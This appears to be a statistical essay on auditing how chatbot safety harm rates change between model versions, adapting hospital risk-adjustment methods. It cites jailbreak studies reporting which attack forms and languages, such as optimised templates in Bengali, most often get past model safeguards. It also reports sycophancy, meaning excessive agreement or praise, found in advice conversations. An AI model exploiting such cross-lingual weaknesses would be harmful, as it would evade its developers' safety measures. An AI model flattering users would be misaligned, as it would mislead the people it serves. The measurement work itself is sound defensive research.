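According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the Pro model's results were consistent with its predecessor's, and its text safety and multilingual safety scores moved together. The Flash models changed more. Text safety improved more than multilingual safety in the *Gemini 3.5 Flash* results, but multilingual safety improved four times as much as text safety in the *Gemini 3.6 Flash* results.

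Constant risk is about ratios, so unequal percentage-point changes in a single release do not rule it out. If the multilingual violation rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash was about four times the text rate, both rates fell by the same proportion in the next release.

The two Flash releases are more informative together. If an update lowers the text and multilingual rates by the same proportion, the ratio of the two changes equals the ratio of the two rates, and the update leaves that ratio unchanged. The first Flash update implies a multilingual rate 0.67 times the text rate (2.6 / 3.9), and the second implies one 4.0 times the text rate (5.45 / 1.35). These ratios cannot both be right, so risk was not constant in at least one update. This assumes that Google DeepMind used the same prompts and grading throughout and that the changes were not mostly noise. A revised set of multilingual prompts could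 produce the same pattern.

A developer can also change a factor's effect without retraining the model. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with API access without a system prompt. The access route (website or API) is therefore a risk factor, and its effect can change whenever Anthropic edits those instructions.

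In the same evaluation, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 on election integrity, while the two models behaved broadly similarly in long conversations. This suggests that Opus 5 improved on one topic, although the election test was new.

Test prompts often change between releases too. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Opus 4.1 on requests that violated its policies. Anthropic had added policy areas and replaced some prompts since the release of Opus 4, and it ran the Opus 4.1 test only in English. This figure and the one published at Opus 4's release are therefore based on different mixes of requests.

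### When one factor changes another's effect

The effect of language can change even when the model stays the same, because it may depend on which jailbreaks people use. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, sent 200 harmful requests to several models in ten languages. They sent each request plainly, then as a logical formula, then inside a template that other researchers had optimised against GPT-4o. GPT-4o is now an old model, but its results show the problem clearly:

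| Form of request | English | Turkish | Bengali | Bengali divided by English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Logical formula | 61.0% | 54.0% | 63.0% | 1.0 |
| Optimised template | 15.0% | 5.0% | 82.0% | 5.5 |

The twofold difference for plain requests is uncertain because it comes from 16 unsafe responses in Bengali and 8 in English. The large difference for the template is much more certain because it also appeared in a second set of 520 requests, where the template drew unsafe responses 92.5% of the time in Bengali and 11.0% in English.

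Suppose 90% of requests in each language are plain and the other 10% use the template. GPT-4o's unsafe rate would be 5.1% in English and 15.4% in Bengali, three times as high. If the attackers then switched to logical formulas, the rates would be 9.7% and 13.5%, and the Bengali rate would be only 1.4 times the English one. An analyst who recorded only whether a request was a jailbreak would see the effect of Bengali fall by more than half and could mistake this for better safety training. Recording the jailbreak family would avoid that mistake.

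Atil and colleagues found a different pattern in Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests drew unsafe responses 6.0% of the time in English and 1.5% of the time in Bengali. With the template, the rate was zero in English, 13% in Bengali and 47.5% in Swahili. Reference rates from GPT-4o would have predicted Sonnet 4's rates poorly. However, the study covered only one version of each model, so its results can't show how the effects of language and the template changed over time.

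An attack can even lower the risk. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, both plainly and in the form of eleven jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. But three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, responded unsafely less often to the jailbreaks than to the plain prompts.

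The models may have learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it whatever it contains, or they may have failed to understand the disguised request. The judge may also have misread unusual responses. Maple and colleagues say they cannot tell these explanations apart from their results. If a developer trained a new version to refuse anything in the form of a jailbreak, a reference model that treated every jailbreak as high-risk would predict far too many harms, and O/E would fall further as attacks increased.

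Jailbreaks also changed the effect of topic. Plain prompts about sexual content drew unsafe responses 20.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% for violent crime, a ratio of 13. With jailbreaks, the rates were almost equal, at 17.7% for sexual content and 16.7% for violent crime. If jailbreaks made up 10% of requests on both topics, the rate for sexual content would be about 6.5 times the rate for violent crime. The ratio of 13 is very uncertain, because each topic had 192 plain responses and only 3 of those about violent crime were unsafe.

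The judge's errors make all of these figures less reliable. Maple and colleagues report that, in tests against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it had flagged safe responses that often throughout the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would have had a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%. The reported average under attack was half that, so the judge must have wrongly flagged safe responses far less often on the benchmark than in the tests against human labels. Its error rate may also have differed between plain and disguised prompts. The three negative results are a reason to check whether jailbreaks still raise risk in a new version, but they are weak evidence that the models were safer under attack.

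### Why a new version may respond to different attacks

An attack type's effect can change between versions because developers train models against it, but a model's general ability may matter too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, tested eleven jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models and ordered the models by release date. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within the same family. However, they sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones, because the smaller models could not follow complicated jailbreak instructions and gave confused or off-topic answers that were no use to the attacker.

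This could produce an interaction even if a developer improved refusals for all types of request. A more capable version might refuse more simple requests but also understand more of the complicated attacks that its predecessor could not follow. The direction is hard to predict. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, attacks raised the unsafe rate of the three smaller models by about 21 points on average, while the average change for the five larger models was close to zero.

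Huang and colleagues found that attack methods became less successful overall, but the proportional change may have differed between methods. Their test set had only 60 harmful questions, so each combination of method and model had 60 attempts. If 6 of them succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. A test of that size can detect a general decline across many methods, but it could easily miss a doubling in the success rate of one.

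Some of the change may be random. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models trained on 25 collections of data. They pretrained three models on each collection, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values and the order of the data. They then gave each pretrained model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order in each. They sent each of the resulting models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and measured how often it failed to refuse.

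| What two models shared | Average correlation between their results |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but a different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pretraining run failed to refuse almost the same set of prompts. A new run on the same data changed which prompts the model failed to refuse nearly as much as new data did. When the researchers repeated one run with its original seed, the correlation between its failures and the original's was still only about 0.84, because small differences in how the hardware performs calculations can change the result of training.

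The relative strength of attacks also changed. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates across pairs of models. The same template was the most successful against both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run and 27% of pairs with a new pretraining run. When one template's success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than another's on one model, the order reversed on the other model in 2% of pairs from the same run and 25% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

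A developer who pretrains a new base model should therefore expect some attack effects to change, even if the data and safety training stay the same. How much they would change in a large commercial model is unknown. The models in this study had at most 1 billion parameters, and Chang and colleagues measured whether a model refused, which is a looser test than whether its answer was harmful. Each template's success rate came from only 5 to 24 prompts, so chance accounts for some of the changes in rank.

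The effects can also change between versions that share a base model. The correlation of 0.984 applies to models whose safety training differed only in the order of the examples. Developers normally change the examples themselves when they release an update, often to deal with the attacks that worked best against the previous version.

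## Testing whether a factor's effect has changed

Nicholl advised analysts to look for interactions before adjusting, and Mohammed and colleagues used logistic regression to do this for the four English hospitals. The same regression works for model versions. It needs one row per audited request, with the version that served it, its risk factors, the reviewers' verdict and the reference model's predicted probability of harm.

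### The offset regression

The analyst works in this order:

1. Convert each predicted probability e to its *logit*, the logarithm of the odds, log(e / (1 − e)).
2. Enter that logit in a logistic regression of the recorded harms as an *offset*, a term that always keeps a coefficient of 1.
3. Add a term for each version, so that a version can be safer or riskier overall than the reference model predicts.
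4. Add terms that let one factor, such as language, have a different effect in each version, and test whether they improve the fit.
5. Take those terms out and repeat step 4 with the next factor.

For requests in English or language L, the equation at step 4 is:

logit(p_i) = logit(e_i) + a_v + b_v x_i

Here p_i is the probability that request i gets a harmful response, e_i is the reference model's prediction, v is the version, and x_i is 1 for a request in L and 0 for one in English. The *interaction odds ratio* is exp(b_v). A value of 1 means that language has the effect the reference model predicts.

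In the earlier example, the harm rate per 10,000 went from 1 to 2 in English and from 10 to 4 in L. With version 1's rates as the reference, exp(a_2) is 2.0, because the English odds doubled, and exp(b_2) is 0.2, because L now doubles the risk relative to English instead of multiplying it by ten, as the reference model predicts. The harm rate in L fell by 60%, since 2.0 × 0.2 = 0.4, but an analyst could misread the 0.2 as an 80% fall.

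To find out whether the effect of language changed from one version to the next, the analyst has to compare b_2 with b_1. Testing each against zero is not enough, because both can differ from zero and still be equal, in which case language has the same effect in both versions and risk is constant between them. A developer can still compare a single version with a reference, as Mohammed and colleagues compared each hospital with the national model, to see which of the reference's factor effects are out of date.

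The usual method is a *likelihood ratio test*. The likelihood is the probability that a fitted model gives to the harms that reviewers recorded. The analyst fits the regression with one language effect for both versions, then with a separate effect for each, and doubles the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods. If the effect hasn't changed, the result exceeds 3.84 in 5% of audits and 6.63 in 1%. Mohammed and colleagues chose the 1% threshold. These thresholds apply to one extra term and are higher when the factor has more categories.

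Testing one factor at a time can also lead an analyst to attribute a change to the wrong factor. If jailbreaks are more common in language L than in English and a new version resists jailbreaks better, the effect of L will seem to fall. An analyst who finds several interactions should therefore fit them in the same model.

### How many harms the test needs

When harms are rare, the precision of the interaction ratio depends almost entirely on four harm counts, one for each language in each version:

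standard error of the log ratio = √(1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + 1/h₃ + 1/h₄)

To get the 95% interval, the analyst divides and multiplies the ratio by exp(1.96 × standard error). The table shows the expected harms in two audits of the example, both with a true ratio of 0.2.

| | 1,000,000 requests per version | 50,000 requests per version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, English | 90 | 4.5 |
| Version 1, L | 100 | 5 |
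| Version 2, English | 120 | 6 |
| Version 2, L | 160 | 8 |
| Standard error | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 95% interval | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.04 to 1.05 |
| Likelihood ratio statistic | 70 | 3.5 |

The larger audit shows clearly that the effect changed. In the smaller one, a fivefold change is not significant even at the 5% level, and an audit of that size would miss it about half the time. A more ordinary change is even harder to detect. If the effect of L had fallen from ten times the English risk to five times, reviewers would need to grade about 520,000 responses per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

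A small count in any one stratum makes the estimate imprecise. With 5 harms in one stratum, the margin of error is at least a factor of 2.4 in either direction, however many harms reviewers find in the others. A non-significant result soon after a release therefore doesn't show that risk is constant. The interval is more useful than the significance result, because a range of 0.04 to 1.05 shows that the audit could not settle whether the factor's effect had changed.

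Reference rates from a small audit can make the evidence of a change look stronger than it is, because the regression treats the offset as exact. If an analyst takes the offset from 50,000 version 1 responses and fits the regression only to version 2's responses, the interval becomes 0.07 to 0.58 and the change looks significant. Including version 1's responses and comparing b_2 with b_1 restores the correct interval.

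Interactions are hard to detect even when the outcome is common. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, found that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a treatment's overall effect has only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size. It would need four times as many patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that in balanced data the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect. Detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect therefore takes 4² = 16 times the sample. The chatbot audit isn't balanced, but its ratio is also close to two, with a standard error of 0.19 for the interaction and 0.09 for the raw change between versions.

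It is unreliable to replace the interaction test with separate tests in each group and note where the result is significant, as some analysts do. In 7% to 64% of the trials simulated by Brookes and colleagues, depending on the trial's characteristics, an effect was significant in only one subgroup. The formal interaction test gave no more false positives than expected.

The AI benchmark *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models office tools and asked them to do clearly harmful things in five languages. One system prompt told the models to refuse unethical requests, and a neutral one did not. Harmful actions were significantly more common in Portuguese than in English with the ethical prompt (P = 0.0065) but not with the neutral one (P = 0.18). These tests did not compare the two effects with each other, so they don't show that the prompt changed the effect of Portuguese.

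Rare harms also lead to counts of zero. With the ethical prompt, 11 of the 30 models had the same harm rate in Portuguese and English, mostly because they did nothing harmful in either. Those models provide almost no information about the ratio of harm rates between the languages. In an ordinary logistic regression, a stratum with no harms drives the estimated effect towards minus infinity, a problem called *separation*.

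In one analysis, Varewyck and colleagues dealt with separation by excluding two hospitals, one with 5 patients and no deaths and the other with 22 patients and one death. They also used the *Firth correction*, which keeps the estimates finite. When language is the only factor and has a separate effect in each version, the correction is equivalent to adding half a harmful response and half a harmless one to each stratum. This makes the estimate usable, but it is still based on almost no evidence.

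### Interactions too small to matter

An automated judge can grade far more responses than human reviewers can, which creates the opposite problem of detecting changes too small to matter. With 100 million graded responses per version in the example, a change of only 4% in the effect of L would be statistically significant. Suppose the English rate stayed the same and the rate in L fell by 4%. O/E on the new traffic would be 0.965 and direct standardisation to the old traffic would give 0.979, a difference that would affect few decisions.

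In the Swedish stroke data, too, statistically significant interactions barely changed most hospitals' adjusted death rates. Varewyck and colleagues therefore advise paying most attention to factors whose distribution differs substantially between hospitals. For a chatbot, those are the factors whose share of traffic changed.

A developer should therefore decide in advance how large an interaction would change the decision. Suppose the developer will keep version 2 only if it is safer than version 1 on current traffic, where 40% of requests are in L. The English rate has doubled to 2 per 10,000. If the interaction ratio is k, version 2's rate in L is 20k per 10,000, and its overall rate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20k = 1.2 + 8k. This is below version 1's rate of 4.6 when k is below 0.425.

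The interval from the larger audit, 0.14 to 0.29, is entirely below that limit, so the developer can keep version 2. The interval from the smaller audit includes the limit, so the developer needs more graded responses. This calculation treats the doubling in English as exact; a full calculation would also allow for its uncertainty.

The required level of confidence is a separate choice. Lindmark and colleagues simulated comparisons of 76 Swedish hospitals to see how often different rules would identify those with above-average risk after a stroke. The usual rule, which requires 95% confidence that a hospital is worse than average, found only 25% of them and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. Requiring 50% confidence found 77% but wrongly flagged 19%. Of the hospitals that the usual rule did not flag, only 54% truly had average or lower risk.

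Lindmark and colleagues suggest a less cautious rule for a private early warning than for a published verdict. That seems right for AI audits too. If detecting an interaction would only lead a developer to grade more responses in L, a false alarm wastes little effort, while missing a real interaction could leave a misleading harm rate in use for months.

### Many languages and many releases

A developer who compares 39 languages with English at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms per release, or about 23 a year with monthly releases, even if no effect has changed. The 1% level reduces this to about five a year. Mohammed and colleagues faced the same problem with diagnosis, where 56 diagnosis groups in four hospitals produced 224 interaction terms.

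One remedy is a single likelihood ratio test of all 39 language terms together. The 5% limit rises from 3.84 to about 54.6, and the developer gets one answer for the whole factor. But the test can miss a moderate change in one language if the other 38 didn't change.

Another is the *Holm correction*, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a set of tests below 5%. The analyst sorts the P values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. Once a corrected value reaches 0.05, the analyst treats it and all later ones as non-significant. With 39 languages, the smallest P value has to be below about 0.0013 to count as significant, so the correction makes it even harder to detect changes in rarely used languages.

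The result also depends on which tests are corrected together. Bonás and colleagues corrected for four languages under each system prompt separately. With the neutral prompt, harmful actions were then significantly more common in Hindi than in English, at a corrected P of 0.035. Their published figures imply that correcting for all eight tests together would have raised it to about 0.059. The finding also lost significance, with a corrected P of 0.081, when they used only the 102 of 108 scenarios with complete data. A developer should choose which tests to correct together before seeing any results, and include any tests repeated as the audit grows.

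### Sampling where harms are scarce

A developer can get more information from the same number of graded responses by choosing which ones to grade. Suppose language M has the same harm rates as L but makes up only 0.5% of traffic in both periods. If reviewers graded responses to 1,000,000 randomly chosen requests per version, they would expect to find 5 harms in M for version 1 and 2 for version 2. The margin of error for the interaction ratio would be a factor of 5.2 in either direction. If they instead drew 10% of each sample from M, they would expect 100 and 40 harms, and the margin would shrink to a factor of 1.6.

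The sample then has a different mix of languages from the traffic, so version 1's harm rate in the sample would be 1.9 per 10,000, compared with 1.045 per 10,000 in all traffic. To correct this, the analyst weights each language's harm rate by that language's share of all traffic. The interaction ratio doesn't need this correction if reviewers chose requests by language alone, because it compares rates within each language.

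Oversampling does not always help. L already has 10% of version 1's traffic and 40% of version 2's, so splitting each sample evenly between L and English would make the estimate slightly worse. The samples would contain more harms in L but fewer in English, and the formula uses both counts. An analyst should look for the smallest expected harm count, which isn't always in the language with the least traffic.

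Researchers can also study rare harmful answers to a given request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses *importance sampling*, which means drawing answers from a deliberately less safe variant of the model and weighting each by how likely the real model was to produce it, relative to the variant. If the variant gives a harmful answer one time in 10 and the real model one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as 0.001. The main difficulty is building a variant that produces the same harmful behaviour as the real model. A developer would need one for each version, and a poor variant for one version could itself create an apparent interaction.

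### Random slopes

Estimating a separate effect for every language gives wild results for the languages with few harms. *Random slopes* steady them by treating the effects as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one, whose spread the model estimates from all the data. The model then pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls the noisy ones hardest. If τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, each estimate keeps this share of its distance from the average:

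share kept = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

Suppose the effects of most languages hardly change between versions, so the average interaction ratio is 1, and τ is 0.3 on the log scale. In the audit with 50,000 requests per version, pooling would move the estimate for L from 0.2 to 0.84, leaving 11% of its distance from 1 on the log scale. With 1,000,000 requests per version, it would leave 72% of that distance, and the estimate would be 0.32. Pooling prevents false alarms, but in the smaller audit it would hide most of a real fivefold change.

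Lloren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring hospital-specific disparities by dual eligibility and race to reduce health inequities*, developed a random-slope method for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. They asked whether patients who also qualified for Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, returned to hospital within 30 days more often than other patients of the same hospital. In simplified form, the model is:

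logit(p_ij) = risk factors + g_j + (β + d_j) x_ij

Here g_j is hospital j's general effect, x_ij shows whether patient i also has Medicaid, β is the average effect of Medicaid status, and d_j is how much the effect at hospital j differs from that average. For a chatbot, versions could take the place of hospitals. But with only two versions, the model has just one change from which to estimate a spread, so pooling works better across many languages or a long series of releases.

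| Condition | Admissions | Hospitals | Average odds ratio | Variance of the slopes | P value for the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 501,429 | 4,220 | 1.09 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| Heart failure | 1,162,288 | 4,639 | 1.07 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| Pneumonia | 1,475,989 | 4,692 | 1.05 | 0.011 | below 0.0001 |

For pneumonia, a variance of 0.011 means the odds ratio lies between about 0.85 and 1.29 at 95% of hospitals. Medicaid status therefore raises the risk at many hospitals and lowers it at some. For heart attacks, Lloren and colleagues found no significant variation, but the estimated variance implies a range from 0.94 to 1.27. Half a million admissions were too few to distinguish that range from a constant effect, even though about one patient in six returned to hospital.

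It is also much easier to show that effects vary than to identify where they vary. Only seven hospitals had a pneumonia gap significantly different from zero. Lloren and colleagues checked their results on hospitals with at least 25 patients, including 12 in each group. That minimum would be too low for rare harms. Twelve heart attack patients with Medicaid have about 2.6 readmissions on average, while a chatbot with 10 harms per 10,000 requests in L would need 2,600 requests to produce as many harms.

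The precision needed depends on how the estimate will be used. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) compares patient groups within hospitals, but its slides for a cancer hospital programme state that it neither publishes the results nor uses them to set payments (CMS, 2024). Maryland's hospital regulator, HSCRC, does base hospital payments partly on such slopes. It estimates how readmission risk changes with an index called PAI at each hospital, and rewards progress towards cutting the gap by at least half in eight years. Such payments depend on the estimate for a single hospital, which is the least certain part of the model.

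AI researchers use the same kind of pooling. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies it to a benchmark whose tasks range from 200 to 20,000 questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) pools results from 54 models on nine benchmarks and notes that a model's strengths on particular benchmarks can change the rankings even when average performance stays the same.

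Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, estimated a separate language effect for each of 61 model configurations from 1.9 million responses in ten languages. Jailbreaks against Grok models succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Many of the configurations were the same model with different sampling settings, so the evidence comes from far fewer than 61 separate models. Still, a single language effect for all configurations would have had the wrong direction for some of them.

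Varewyck and colleagues avoided random effects for the hospitals themselves because these can hide unusual performance, especially at small hospitals. A possible compromise is the *horseshoe prior*, which Zhang and colleagues used for the effects of individual prompts in each language. It pulls most estimates close to zero but allows a large one when the data support it. This suits a developer who expects most languages to stay the same and a few to change a lot.

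### With and without the factor

The most direct check is to recompute the adjusted comparison in different ways. Dropping the factor, as Jacques and colleagues did with comorbidity, shows how much the result depends on it. Allowing the factor a separate effect in each version shows how much of the result comes from assuming constant risk.

| How the model treats language | Version 2's rate divided by version 1's, with 10% in L | With 40% in L |
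|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| One effect for both versions | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| A separate effect in each version | 1.16 | 0.61 |

The three results in the example differ in direction, so a developer should not publish any one of them alone. If they had all been within a few per cent of each other, the interaction would hardly matter for that comparison, whatever its P value.

Estimating separate effects can give a worse answer when data are scarce. Varewyck and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients in 50 hospitals, with real interactions between hospital and risk factor. When the risk factor had a skewed distribution, the indirectly standardised results were less biased without the interaction terms, because the fuller model was too hard to fit. If adding the terms changes the result a lot and the harm counts are small, the developer needs more data before choosing either figure.

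### What an interaction leaves unexplained

An interaction odds ratio does not show what caused it. In the earlier Zulu example, the ratio is 0.5 whether a new detector mislabelled English requests, attackers stopped using Zulu, or safety training worked. A larger audit would narrow the interval around 0.5 but would not show which of these explanations is correct. A ratio of 1 can also result from two changes that cancel out, such as safety training that halves the risk in L while new attacks double it.

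The test can still show people where to look. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to find prompts that were unexpectedly difficult for AI models to handle safely in particular languages, and native speakers then read them. The readers found both severe mistranslations and correct translations of culturally specific ideas, which the statistical model had flagged in the same way.

A developer can also split version 1's audited requests into an early half and a late half and run the same test as if the halves were two versions. The model is the same in both, so if the effect of L differs between them, the requests, the labels or the grading must have been changing before version 2 was released. If the effect doesn't differ, the model becomes a more likely explanation for a later change, provided that each half has enough harms to reveal a difference and that nothing else changed on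 the day of the release.

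## Choosing a comparison that holds when effects differ

After a test shows that a factor's effect changed between two versions, the developer still needs a way to compare them. Five kinds of comparison do not assume constant risk.

| Comparison | What a developer learns | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate results for each stratum | Which requests became riskier or safer | Enough harms in each stratum | Small counts, or too many results to read |
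| Direct standardisation | Which version is safer on a stated mix | A rate for each version in every stratum | A different mix can reverse the ranking |
| Direct risk standardisation | The same, when there are many risk factors | A risk model fitted to both versions | Requests with the same score may have changed differently |
| Replay | How both versions respond to the same requests | Stored conversations and access to both versions | Stored users cannot react to the new version |
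| Random assignment | How the versions compare in live use | Both versions in service at once | An average can hide a stratum that got worse |

### Separate results for each stratum

The developer can publish the harm rate in each stratum without combining them. For the chatbot with English and language L, the rate per 10,000 rose from 1 to 2 in English and fell from 10 to 4 in L with version 2. When rates move in opposite directions, the report should include the break-even share, which here is the share of requests in L at which both versions have the same overall harm rate. That share is about 14%, and version 2 is safer overall when L makes up more than that.

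Each stratum's share of traffic should appear next to its rate. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal advice, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic worked on relationships first because that topic produced the most sycophantic conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

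A report with thousands of strata is too long to read. A developer could instead list the strata with the most traffic, the most harms or the largest changes, and combine the rest in one row. But that row covers a mixture of requests, so its rate can change when the mixture does. Rates in small strata also swing widely by chance, and a reader who looks only for the worst result will often find one of these swings.

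### A fixed reference mix

Some decisions need a single number. Direct standardisation to a fixed mix is a good way to get one, because a version that is safer in every stratum always has the lower standardised rate. If neither version is safer in every stratum, the choice of mix can decide which one ranks first:

| Reference mix | Share of L | Version 1 | Version 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
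| Population of the countries served | 5% | 1.45 | 2.10 | 1.45 |
| Traffic before the release | 10% | 1.90 | 2.20 | 1.16 |
| Current traffic | 40% | 4.60 | 2.80 | 0.61 |
| Both languages equally | 50% | 5.50 | 3.00 | 0.55 |

The 5% share of people who speak L is invented. With the same four harm rates, version 2 is 45% worse on the first mix and 45% better on the last.

The right mix depends on whose risk matters, which statistics can't determine. Weighting by current traffic counts every request equally, so a rarely used language hardly affects the result. If each language gets the same weight instead, one request in a rare language can count as much as thousands in English. Weighting by population includes people who don't use the chatbot yet, perhaps because it works badly in their language.

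A developer deciding whether to keep version 2 next month should use the mix of traffic expected that month. A regulator comparing several companies needs one mix for all of them, and might reasonably prefer the population's. Each should choose its mix before seeing the results, and publish it. Otherwise a developer could pick whichever mix makes the new release look best.

A fixed mix also goes out of date. If a later release cut the rate in L from 4 to 2 and left the English rate unchanged, the standardised rate would fall by 29% with weights from current traffic but by only 9% with weights from the old traffic, which contains little of L. When the developer updates the mix, they should recalculate the earlier versions' rates with the new weights, because a change in weights could otherwise look like a change in the model.

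Empty strata are the main practical limit on direct standardisation. When Nicholl and colleagues applied it to 146 English hospitals, the weights each hospital could use often added up to less than 0.8, so more than a fifth of the reference mix was missing. They considered rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. In the example of the hospital that admits no children, that hospital is 20% worse than the other for the patients both treat, but it looks 20% better without rescaling and only 7% worse with it. Rescaling also gives each hospital its own weights, which brings back the problem with the SMR.

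Merging categories or collecting data for longer fills some of the gaps. A developer can also test a model version with requests in a language it has not yet received. These requests may differ from what real users of that language would ask, so the report should mark that stratum's rate as coming from a test.

Even a stratum with some data may have too little for direct standardisation. Evans and colleagues consider the method unlikely to be suitable unless there are many events.

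### Standardising by predicted risk

Nicholl and colleagues proposed a way round empty strata in 2013, called *direct risk standardisation*. It replaces thousands of combinations of risk factors with about ten levels of predicted risk. For model versions, the steps would be:

1. Fit one risk model to the pooled requests of all versions and calculate each request's predicted risk.
2. Sort the requests by predicted risk and divide them into about ten categories, each with roughly the same number of harms.
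3. Calculate each version's actual harm rate in each category.
4. Multiply each rate by that category's share of all the pooled requests, and add up the results.

Dividing the total by the overall harm rate gives an index that can be interpreted like an SMR. The categories contain equal numbers of harms because, if they contained equal numbers of requests, the low-risk categories would have almost no harms. In the hospital data, the rankings based on ten categories were almost identical to those based on 25, with a correlation of 0.998.

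Nicholl and colleagues found that the new index closely matched the SMR at the 146 hospitals. At nine emergency centres in a second dataset, the two measures never differed by more than 0.03. Conventional direct standardisation gave noticeably different results. Two hospitals it placed among the worst eight were not among the worst 40 on the new index.

The close match with the SMR shows that the method works in ordinary conditions, but not that it corrects a badly distorted comparison. The hospitals treated similar mixes of patients, so the SMR had little bias for the method to correct. Nicholl and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much their findings depend on these examples.

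It also cannot fully repair a comparison in which the risk score means different things in the two versions. Suppose the risk model predicts 10 harms per 10,000 for both ordinary requests in L and English jailbreaks, so both fall into the same category. Version 2 cuts the rate in L to 4 and leaves the rate for English jailbreaks at 10. If 80% of the category's requests are in L one month, version 2's rate for the category is 5.2. If L's share falls to 20% the next month, the rate rises to 8.8, although version 2 has not changed. Adding more categories would not help, because the two kinds of request have the same score and cannot be separated by it.

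The weights can also make the ranking depend on how long the developer kept version 1 in service. If language is the only risk factor, the categories are the two languages, and the method becomes direct standardisation to the pooled traffic. With equal traffic from both versions, the pooled share of L is 25% and version 2's rate is 23% lower than version 1's. If version 1 had been in service longer and handled nine times as many requests as version 2, the pooled share would be 13% and version 2's rate would be 4% higher.

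If the effect of language has changed, a developer can avoid both problems by keeping language as a separate factor, grouping requests by predicted risk within each language, and taking the weights from a published mix. The risk score then has to keep the same meaning only within each language, which is a weaker assumption than constant risk for every factor.

### Replaying the same requests

A developer can send the same sample of requests to two model versions, whereas two hospitals treat different patients. Both versions then have the same case mix, including any risk factors that nobody recorded. The developer can therefore run version 1 on a sample of the new traffic and count the harms, instead of estimating them with a risk model.

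In an invented example, the developer replays 1,000,000 requests from current traffic, 40% of them in L, and grades both versions' responses. Each request then falls into one of four groups:

| | Both harmful | Only version 1 harmful | Only version 2 harmful | Neither harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 20 | 80 | 599,860 |
| L | 120 | 280 | 40 | 399,560 |
| All | 160 | 300 | 120 | 999,420 |

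Version 1 gave 460 harmful responses and version 2 gave 280. The difference comes entirely from the *discordant pairs*, the 420 requests for which only one version's response was harmful. If the versions were equally risky on this traffic, those pairs would split about evenly. *McNemar's test* measures how uneven the split is:

(300 − 120)² / (300 + 120) = 77

This is far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. When the counts are small, it is safer to use an exact test that treats each discordant pair as a coin toss.

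Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Version 2 had 180 fewer harms, with a standard error of √420 = 20.5, so the 95% interval runs from 140 to 220. If the two versions had answered separate samples with the same harm counts, the standard error would be √740 = 27.2 and the interval would run from 127 to 233. The gain comes from the 160 requests to which both versions responded harmfully, and without any such overlap pairing would not have narrowed the interval.

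The result still depends on the mix of languages. Version 2 caused 39% fewer harms overall, the same improvement as with O/E, but the discordant pairs split 80 to 20 against it in English and 280 to 40 in its favour in L. To estimate the result for other traffic, the developer has to weight each language's rates by its share of that traffic.

### How well OpenAI's replays predicted harm rates

OpenAI replays production conversations before releasing a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method and compare its forecasts with what happened after release. They sampled user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with one model in the GPT-5 series, deleted everything after each sampled message, and had the next model write the reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.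 After release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts was right for 7 of 13 (54%). Thirteen cases is a small sample. Three of the six misses on difficult prompts were in extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not predict a direction.

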